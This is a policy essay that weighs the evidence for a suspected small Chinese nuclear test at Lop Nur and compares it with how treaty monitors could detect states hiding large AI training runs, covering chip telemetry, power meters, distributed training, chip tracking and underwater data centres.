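Small seismic events are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June across an area of roughly 750 by 780 km, using a method that compares new signals with those of known events. The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. At least one of the 30 was already in the network's reviewed bulletin, and the rest were missing from it. A computer generated the list and analysts have not checked it, so some of the events may be false.

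If these events were spread evenly, about 1.2 a day would fall within 150 km of the test site. The chance of finding at least one there would be about 70 percent on any given day and about 5 percent in any given hour. The true figures near Lop Nur may be much lower, because most of Kitov's events were in areas already known to be active.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what American officials knew before they looked at the seismic data. If they already knew from intelligence the hour of a planned test, a signal at that time would be fairly strong evidence. If they knew only the date, it would be weaker. A search through years of records for something suspicious near Lop Nur would eventually find something. DiNanno gave a date and, eleven days later, Yeaw gave the minute, but neither explained how the United States had determined them.

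Twenty of Kitov's 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industrial activity. The event at 09:18 falls in this period, so a human cause is somewhat more likely than an earthquake. The timing does little to distinguish a nuclear test from mining, though, because a test team and a mining crew would both prefer to work by day.

### Why silence would have proved little

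Outside experts had no known signal to examine between 6 and 17 February. This weakened the accusation only slightly, because they would probably have missed a muffled test of this size anyway. But the absence of a signal can never make a test more likely.

Supporters of the accusation therefore cannot treat both a faint signal and no signal as evidence of a muffled test. If the faint signal at Makanchi makes such a test more likely, then the absence of any signal would have made it less likely, if only slightly.

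Much the same reasoning applies to what the two governments say. China would deny a test whether or not it had carried one out, so its denial is weak evidence of innocence. SWP treats China's lack of convincing counterarguments as evidence against it, but a government that had not tested might also refuse to open its test site to a rival. The American accusation is somewhat more informative, because a false claim could embarrass Washington if China disproved it. But the administration was already looking for reasons to resume testing, which limits the accusation's value as evidence.

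### What other evidence could help?

Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's post during the first Trump administration, finds the accusation "highly credible". In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), he infers that officials have secret intelligence because they spoke of several tests and of preparations that no seismometer could have revealed. His inference is plausible, since a State Department report drafted before 22 June 2020 already raised concerns about excavation and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, and had a classified annex. UNITED24 Media's *Is China quietly testing nuclear weapons despite the global ban* cites a Washington Post report from March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests in recent years.

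Outsiders cannot judge how good this intelligence is, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it existed. Ford is not neutral either, since he had been recommending small American tests for years. Intelligence would add most if it came from a source independent of Makanchi, such as an intercepted message about the test. If the agencies instead relied partly on the seismic signal to conclude that China tested on 22 June, treating their conclusion as separate evidence would count the signal twice.

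Satellite images have so far been little help. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Workers could have dug a chamber before March, or somewhere else on the large site, so the lack of change is only slight evidence against a test there. Evidence of new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur is also ambiguous, because China would need them for permitted experiments as well. SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites.

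Radioactive gas would be much stronger evidence, since it could distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any. But a well-contained test might release very little, and it is too late to look for xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days.

More seismic data would probably be the easiest way to make progress. The United States could publish the comparison behind Yeaw's phrase "probable explosion", including how many small earthquakes and blasts it used and how many of them resembled the event at 09:18. SWP reports that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. If so, their records could improve the estimate of its location. China could release data from its own stations, which are closer. In the report that Ford quotes, the State Department accused China of frequently blocking data from its monitoring stations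 to Vienna. Yeaw also complained that China had rejected stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its site in Nevada.

If the CTBT were in force, the United States could also ask for an on-site inspection, but inspectors would first need a better location than two points 60 km apart. Osugi suggests that China could avoid such suspicions by giving advance notice of chemical explosions above 300 tons, but a tamped blast of magnitude 2.75 would fall far below that threshold. A useful arrangement would have to cover explosions of a few tons, at least near the test sites. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has called for technical talks on voluntary measures to detect and deter very small tests, which could begin before the treaty enters into force.

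## Which ways of hiding AI computing have been examined, and with what results?

Several groups have drafted international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. In 1959 Latter raised the question of whether a determined state could cheat on the test ban unnoticed, and the same question applies to these agreements. Researchers have begun to study ways of cheating before any such agreement is in force. They have measured some on real chips, simulated others and assessed the rest with engineering arguments.

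### What an agreement would monitor

Developers train a large AI model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (parameters). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and can last for months. The chips have to exchange data very quickly, so developers usually keep them in one data centre. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

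An agreement could limit chips, data centres or training runs. A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a data centre by its computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. MIRI would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and monitor those above $10^{22}$. It would also require owners to register any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other proposals that would ban runs only above $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ operations.

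In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors' two main tasks would be checking that known data centres do only what their operators declare, and checking that nobody has hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. The proposed methods range from security features built into chips and sensors placed beside them to whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

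The evidence on evasion is strongest for single machines and weakest for secret sites.

| Way of hiding | Kind of evidence | Who must cooperate for detection to work |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising training on one machine | Measured on real chips | The operator, who must accept protected chip readings or a probe on the power cables |
| Disguising training in a whole data centre | Simulated, with some costs measured on one chip | The operator, who must admit an outside power meter |
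| Spreading training over many small sites | Simulated by extrapolating from published experiments | States that register chips and admit inspectors, and staff willing to report |
| Hiding a data centre on land | Chip counts, and satellite images of known sites | Nobody for satellites; power companies for electricity records |
| Hiding a data centre under the sea | Reasoned from engineering | Nobody for satellites and ship tracking; the coastal state for most underwater sensors |

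### Disguising training at a known data centre

An operator might declare only inference but secretly train a model and try to disguise the work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this scenario on real chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Nvidia GPUs report telemetry (readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use), and the team recorded nine of these readings once a second. The readings do not expose the model or its data, so operators would have less reason to refuse to share them.

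The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs each. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The team disguised 421 of the training runs.

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of tests. In each round they designed new disguises to fool their classifier, a program that detects from the readings whether a GPU is training a model, and then retrained the classifier on those disguises. This gave them 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they held back one family at a time, trained the classifier on everything else and tested it on the missing family.

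The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall and about 95 percent of the time on most unfamiliar disguises. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, which matters more for an agreement because nobody trains a leading model on a single chip. Its worst results, 43 to 87 percent, were on disguises designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. After retraining on those disguises, it detected them every time.

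A cheat would use the best available disguise, so the classifier's worst results are a better guide to how it would perform against one than its average. The classifier also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, which would mean about 30 false alarms at any moment among 1,000 GPUs doing only permitted work. Inspectors could make it less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

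The method also depends on readings that the operator cannot forge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant hardware and software this requires do not yet exist. Until they do, the telemetry results show only how well inspectors could do if the readings were accurate, which inspectors cannot assume when the operator is dishonest.

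An external sensor avoids this difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training from inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. They then tested four ways of disguising training and still detected at least 99 percent of it under three of them. The disguises reduced the chip's throughput by 28 to 69 percent. But inspectors would need access to the power cables of individual chips, and the study did not test the method in a working data centre.

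### Listening for training from outside the building

A meter on the main power supply would be much less intrusive. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency. They had no recordings from a real facility and tested the detector on simulated ones. With five minutes of data and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The meter would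 need to take only two readings a second.

The team then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, seven of which hid little from the detector. The eighth, a highly irregular schedule, worked much better, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run.

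Longer monitoring improves detection less than one would expect from multiplying independent chances, as in the earlier example of repeated nuclear tests. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, and if each gave an independent chance of detection, almost no run would go undetected all day. About one in eight does, because a run whose rhythm is hard to follow in one period tends to stay that way. The detector would never have raised the alarm for 25 of the 200 simulated runs, however long it monitored them.

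Hiding in this way also makes training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured the loss by training a small language model on one chip. The form of concealment that kept some runs undetected for a day needed 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. Another form needed 267 percent more, yet the detector caught every run that used it within six hours.

These penalties are the least certain part of the study. The test model had 30 million parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion, more than 13,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether the penalty is similar at that scale, and a cheat might find a schedule with a smaller penalty than the ones the team tried.

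The detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training uses published measurements from GPUs and data centres, and grid operators already have to deal with the power swings that training causes, so the detection rate for unconcealed training is plausible. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some permitted work, such as answering large batches of questions together, also has a regular rhythm and could cause more false alarms than the simulation predicts. The simulation also leaves out equipment that smooths a facility's power draw, which an operator might install for innocent reasons. The team plans to record real training on many GPUs with an external meter.

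### Why total energy says little about total computing

A power meter also records how much energy a facility uses. Every operation takes energy, so the total should limit how much computing the operator can hide. The limit is weak because the operator can change the energy per operation by choosing the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings.

Leaving aside cooling and idle power, Kimpson and colleagues express the most computing that the energy total could conceal as

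$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where $\beta$ is the hidden computing as a share of everything the machine could do at full speed, and $h$ is the share that the declared work takes up. The declared work might plausibly cost anything from $r_{\text{low}}$ to $r_{\text{high}}$ in energy per operation, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

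In an example with invented numbers, declared work takes up half of a machine's capacity and could use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 0.8 units. Then $\beta$ is $0.5 \times 0.4 / 0.8$, or 0.25. Secret work could therefore take up a quarter of the machine's capacity without showing up in the energy total.

Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the team put $\beta$ as high as 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one. The 1.16 figure assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat, much like the National Academy of Sciences' upper bound of 7 kt for a hidden nuclear test. A schedule the team worked out in more detail gave a $\beta$ of at least 0.41. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059, or about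 6 percent of capacity.

The unknown energy per operation corresponds to the unknown decoupling factor at Lop Nur, except that inspectors can measure the energy per operation if the operator cooperates.

### Spreading training over many small sites

An operator could also avoid inspected data centres by dividing a training run among many clusters, each too small to need registration. Each cluster would train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those from the others. This requires far less communication than ordinary training, so a normal internet connection may be enough.

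Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to estimate how large a distributed training run could be under MIRI's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site. Its results suggest that a developer could exceed MIRI's threshold of $10^{24}$ operations with hardware worth a couple of million dollars. The hardware would cost tens of millions to exceed $10^{25}$, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and several billion to exceed $10^{26}$, the threshold in a Californian law. Rahman calls this "a severe challenge for regulation and governance".

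The dollar figures overstate the benefit of evasion at the largest scales. Small sites lack the memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for too long. Rahman estimates that a scattered run of $10^{26}$ operations would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ at a single site. At $10^{24}$ operations, there is almost no such loss.

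MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of the same research, is much more reassuring. MIRI has closed part of the gap by adding a memory limit to its definition of a cluster that owners must register. It estimates that evasion would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. It also expects evasion to fail because governments would account for most existing chips when the agreement began, technicians would have to visit every site, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and inspectors who found one site might trace the others.

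How convincing this is depends on the size of the run. MIRI writes of "tens of thousands" of sites, but the simulator's results under the original limit range from two sites for $10^{24}$ operations to about 4,700 for $10^{26}$. If the new limit multiplies these numbers by five, the cheat would need about 10 sites for $10^{24}$ operations, the smallest banned run, and about 24,000 for $10^{26}$.

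If each site had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, a network of 24,000 sites would almost certainly be exposed, while one of 10 sites would have a 99 percent chance of staying secret. MIRI's argument is therefore strong for a very large run and weak for a run just above its own threshold. A lower threshold covers less capable models but makes hiding much easier, as a zero-yield limit does for nuclear tests.

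Other researchers also disagree about how long the present limits would hold. *The Closing Window* (2026) says the memory limit may be enough. If it is not, governments could require even smaller clusters to be registered, which would make monitoring more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheat might disguise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, scattered training could make the largest runs hard to detect.

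The training method has some experimental support. Rahman could check the simulator against results published by the developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained in this scattered way. The method needed less communication than originally assumed in the simulator. But the developers were not trying to keep their project secret, and neither Rahman nor MIRI tested whether inspectors or whistleblowers would find a hidden network.

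### Counting chips and looking for buildings

A secret data centre needs chips, and there are records of who buys them. Koopmanschap and Barten used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how many are unaccounted for. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

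Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That figure is a guess about future tracing, and their own range runs from hundreds of thousands to millions. The bound also leaves out traced chips, which their known owners could still move to a secret site.

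Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified held about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, which leaves 17 million without a confirmed location. Governments that joined an agreement would have better means of finding them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and had no power to inspect anything, while governments could demand declarations and check them against sales records.

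New chips would be easier to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searching for existing hidden chips to become impractical before other kinds of monitoring do.

A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This is probably because large facilities need distinctive cooling towers or chillers, while small ones use cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. The result comes from a single small study, so the smallest detectable size could be lower, especially for intelligence agencies with better images.

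Satellite images cannot show how many chips a data centre holds, even when its location is known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and another in Tennessee. The images did not always match the companies' announcements, so they are a useful independent check on construction. However, both sites were publicly known, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

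Electricity use can also reveal hidden computing. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A constant load of that size is hard to hide, although a state might supply it from its own generators. A 10 MW load would resemble that of a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital complex, so investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart.

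The clue also becomes weaker over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the capacity of 100,000 H100s would need only about 32 MW with chips three years newer, and less than 10 MW with chips six years newer. A monitor with unchanged instruments would gradually become unable to detect facilities of a given capacity. Test-ban monitoring, by contrast, became easier, because networks improved while a 1 kt explosion stayed the same size.

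Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner deliberately hides the site. They think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult, but acknowledge that this judgement is very uncertain.

### Data centres under the sea

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They concluded that only a rich state could do so, and only if it accepted high costs and long delays and cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

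Repairing the cluster would be much harder than powering or cooling it. It would draw about 150 to 200 MW, well within the capacity of existing undersea cables, and seawater would carry away the heat. But faults could be frequent. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Restarting the software fixes some faults, but others require a technician to clean or replug a cable.

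The best practical evidence is Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. That is encouraging for sealed capsules, but Natick drew only 240 kilowatts, had no GPUs and did not train large models. The hypothetical cluster would need more than 600 times the power, and a sealed atmosphere would not help its optical connections as it helped Natick's servers.

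Once in operation, such a site could be very hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that natural variations in sea temperature would usually mask its heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships and wind farms produce a similar hum. A monitor would probably also have to place the microphones in the suspected state's waters.

Monitors have a better chance of detecting such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site needs. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Repair visits would give monitors more chances to detect the site. But they would lose the most useful evidence if a state finished construction before monitoring began or passed it off as ordinary commercial work.

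All of this work is engineering reasoning, and nobody involved built or searched for a test site. But Teague and colleagues considered construction and upkeep from the start, whereas the Fisk panel left them out when it calculated the largest explosions that could be hidden.

Teague and colleagues think that a cheat would more likely choose an old mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries would attract little attention and technicians could make repairs. The studies of land sites provide the least evidence about this case, because they tested satellite images on facilities that nobody had tried to hide.

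## How much weight should an untested evasion scenario carry?

A government that negotiates limits on AI training has to judge ways of cheating that nobody has tried. It may learn of cheating too late if it waits for proof, such as a secret data centre found in an old mine, but it will never sign an agreement if it assumes that a rival can do anything physics allows. The United States faced the same problem with cavity decoupling in 1959, and much of the later confusion came from treating "Could someone cheat?" as a single question.

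### Five questions

Several separate questions are easier to answer:

- Does the effect exist? A small experiment can often settle this. Sterling showed that a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion, and Covenant-72B showed that scattered computers can train a model together.
- Can anyone carry out the whole operation? Neither of these experiments tested that, because neither team had to work in secret.
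- What is the chance of exposure over the operation's full length, from the first purchase to the use of the result?
- What would the cheater gain?
- What would happen without an agreement?

Evidence that answers one question about an evasion scenario may not help answer the next. When Senator Lott spoke of a hidden 70 kt test, he had evidence that the decoupling effect exists but none that anyone could build the cavity it would require.

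Sensors are far from the only way a covert project can be exposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a covert AI project might leave a trail of payments for chips and data centre parts. It would also need staff from a pool of hundreds to thousands of experts, and a monitor could check where those experts are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including some aimed at covert projects.

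People often overlook what would happen without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start their analysis from that case. In their model, a state without a deal stays closed to inspectors and keeps arming, and its rival may respond by arming too or going to war. The fair comparison for an agreement with some cheating is therefore open competition, not a perfect agreement.

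This comparison is more complicated for AI because an agreement can greatly reduce the number of dangerous training runs while making each hidden one matter more. In an open race, a rival's next large model may give it only a small lead because everyone else is training models too. Under a pause, the same model could give a cheater a large lead over the countries that stopped.

### Why worst cases do not multiply

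Analysts sometimes take the most alarming defensible figure for each uncertain quantity and multiply these figures together. The Fisk panel came close to doing this when it applied a decoupling factor of 300 without asking whether anyone could dig the required cavity.

Suppose the size of a hidden training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, the time available and the efficiency of the algorithms. For each quantity, an analyst has a central estimate and a pessimistic estimate three times higher, and thinks the true value has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the pessimistic one. Multiplying the four pessimistic estimates gives a run $3^4 = 81$ times larger than multiplying the four central ones.

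That product is no longer a one-in-ten case. If the four errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the size that the run has a 10 percent chance of exceeding is only

$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

times the central estimate. The chance of a run 81 times larger is about 1 in 200. The analyst has moved from a pessimistic estimate to an extreme one, perhaps without noticing.

Independence is also an assumption, however. A state that began hiding chips years before the agreement might have more of them, more time and better algorithms, all for the same reason. If the four quantities always rise and fall together, a run 81 times larger has a one-in-ten chance. For a real state, the multiple with a one-in-ten chance is probably between 9 and 81, and studying each quantity separately will not show where.

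Optimists make the opposite mistake by listing obstacles and multiplying the chances of overcoming them. If a state must complete four independent steps to cheat, each with a 50 percent chance of success, its chance of completing all four is about 6 percent. But suppose the state is equally likely to be very capable, with a 90 percent chance at every step, or incapable, with a 10 percent chance. Each step still has a 50 percent chance on average, yet the chance of completing all four is 33 percent.

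A better method is to imagine a few specific cheaters, each with a budget, a site and a staff, and trace each one's whole operation. Analysts can then argue about how likely each one is. Teague and colleagues came close to this in their study of underwater data centres.

### Exposure over ten tests

Suppose that a secret nuclear test has a 10 percent chance of exposure. If the risks are independent, a programme of ten tests has a chance of

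$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or 65 percent. A government willing to risk a single test might therefore decide against a programme.

A shared cause also changes this result. The 10 percent might be an average over two equally likely cases, one in which the monitor's methods work well against this site and catch 18 percent of tests, and one in which they work badly and catch 2 percent. The chance of exposure over ten tests is then about 52 percent. In the extreme case, the only risk is a 10 percent chance that the monitor has an informant who would report every test. The chance of exposure is then 10 percent, however many tests the state carries out.

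A cheat also learns from each test that goes unexposed. In the example with two equally likely cases, five such tests make it more likely that the monitor's methods work badly, and the risk of exposure on the sixth falls from 10 to about 7 percent. If the same weakness in monitoring hides every test, repetition deters a cheat less than the simple formula suggests.

### Exposure over one long training run

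A training run is a single long operation, so the risk depends on how long it takes and how visible the site is. The largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If each H100-equivalent performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, a cluster of $N$ of them needs

$$t = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times N}\ \text{seconds}$$

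That is about four years for 10,000 H100-equivalents and about 145 days for 100,000. The table also shows a run of $10^{24}$ operations, MIRI's proposed limit.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | $10^{24}$ operations | $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations | The same model with algorithms ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 145 days |
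| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 14 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days | 3 days |

These times assume that the chips run without interruption and exchange data quickly, so a real hidden project would be slower.

A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would break the limit in MIRI's draft agreement within three days but would need four years to match the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates. How much that cluster matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody knows this, so they chose a low threshold.

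Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has a 5 percent chance of exposure each month. It would have a 9 percent chance of staying secret for four years. A site with 100,000 chips and the same monthly risk would finish in 145 days and have a 78 percent chance of staying secret until then.

But the larger site would be easier to find. If the rate of exposure grows in proportion to the number of chips, the shorter run only offsets the higher rate, and both sites have a 9 percent chance of staying secret. The total risk then depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, which a larger cluster does not reduce. Better algorithms would reduce it. If the cheat needed only a tenth of the operations, the chance of staying secret would rise from 9 to 78 percent at either site. Buying the chips and building the site would add further risks.

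Better algorithms can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to train a given model halves every year. A cheat with 10,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for about as long. The run would end after 2.9 years instead of four, and the site would draw a lot of power for only about half of those 2.9 years.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to restrict some research as well as chips because they expect models trained at their threshold to become more capable each year, possibly much more, as algorithms and data improve. But research is harder to monitor than a data centre. They acknowledge that chip limits alone would leave most of it untouched, since early evidence suggests that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

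### What one success would be worth

One successful training run may matter more than one nuclear test. A test gives designers data about a device, but they usually want more tests and still have to build the weapons. A training run produces the model itself, which the cheating party can copy and run on suitable chips. If the model is good at AI research, it can also help develop its successor. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems produce far more capable ones within months or a few years.

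A single run could still fail or produce a disappointing model. The developers would probably need many smaller experiments beforehand, and they would need chips to run the finished model. A monitor who missed the training could still notice the effects of using the model.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centres, borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that wants to cheat but also to stay hidden. Such a party has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The monitor does not have to make cheating impossible, because a single exposure ends the secrecy.

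False alarms complicate this because a cheat who can blame every anomaly on a faulty sensor loses little by being detected, but the agreement will soon collapse if the monitor treats every fault as a violation. The draft therefore calls for tests to find typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure to investigate them. It leaves open how much covert computing would be enough to matter.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives a more exact condition for deterrence. In each period, a state that has promised not to arm may try to do so secretly. Its chance of success within the period is $\lambda$. If it has not succeeded, the monitor detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. Let $S$ be the total value that the agreement creates compared with having no agreement, and $G$ the gain from successful cheating compared with getting caught and punished. If the secret work costs nothing, a deal is possible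 only when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1 - \lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \lambda\,G$$

The left side is the value the agreement creates multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain. If the secret work is expensive, the condition is easier to meet.

If $\lambda$ is 10 percent and $G$ is twice $S$, the monitor needs only an 11 percent chance of detection in each period. The required chance rises to 44 percent if $G$ is five times $S$, and to 100 percent if it is ten times $S$. Beyond that, no monitoring is good enough because the cheat may succeed before anyone can react.

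Suppose instead that the monitor can react ten times as fast, so that the cheater has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding before the monitor responds. A gain of ten times $S$ then requires only a 9 percent chance of detection. A faster response can therefore matter more than near-certain detection.

Time also matters to the objection that one covert project could be decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that an agreement based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if key states believed this. It answers that with nearly instant verification, a cheat would have to complete the decisive step within perhaps hours. This is a good answer for a declared data centre full of sensors, but it does not help with an undeclared site, where the cheat may have months before anyone notices.

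Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time available for a response could shrink during a pause. In the model, a country that starts six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up in secret. Much of its early progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But chips continue to accumulate during the pause, and after two years the same country would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

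A shorter response time requires better monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

The figures rest on assumed national interests and a scenario in which computing capacity doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. The general result, that a given gap in monitoring becomes more dangerous over time if chips keep accumulating, is more believable. An agreement that also limited chip production would presumably make the danger grow more slowly.

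### How much cheating can an agreement tolerate?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed test bans and agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons or limit American and Soviet arsenals. For each type of agreement, the strongest widely used monitoring system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of monitoring AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control managed.

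Much of the argument concerns preparation. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. They would also need a limited monitoring system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

The historical record omits any violations that nobody found and contains few known attempts, which weakens it as evidence. The failures that Baker found are also the most relevant to hidden data centres. An earlier system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite the inspections. Governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards, but they might not get a second chance with AI if one successful evasion is decisive.

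MIRI expects some cheating but thinks an agreement can survive it. One guess from its team is that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. By the table above, matching the run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take four years with the smaller number and one month with the larger. With a million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound, it would take two weeks. We therefore can't conclude from the number of missing chips alone that the leakage is tolerable.

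MIRI has other reasons for its optimism. Hidden chips wear out, and monitored factories would make them hard to replace. A covert project would also need some of the few leading researchers. If governments discovered such a project, they could respond with anything from sanctions to destroying its data centre. These arguments are strongest if governments share MIRI's fear that superhuman AI could kill everyone. A government that thinks the danger is moderate may be unwilling to accept intrusive inspections or threaten an attack.

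Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that scattered training works well and that algorithms may improve quickly. Even so, they judge that governments could not verify rules for computing in data centres today but could after about five years of serious work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

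Harack and colleagues' method relies on the operator's cooperation. The operator would record what its chips do in a form it cannot later change, then submit samples to a secure facility that both sides have checked. The computers there would report only whether the work had followed the rules. Satellites and spies would have to look for undeclared sites, and Harack and colleagues do not expect these methods to be enough by themselves. Their case is therefore much more convincing for detecting misuse of a known data centre than for detecting a secret one.

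The critics and MIRI could accept the same odds of detecting a secret project and still disagree about the agreement. If one covert project could give a state lasting dominance, even a small chance of success is too high. If it would produce only a somewhat better model, other countries could respond after discovering it. This disagreement is mainly about how powerful the resulting AI would be and how quickly others could catch up, so better detectors will not settle it.

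### The security cost of transparency

Closing every possible loophole can make the inspected state less secure, because inspectors learn more than whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough openness to reassure one side without endangering the other.

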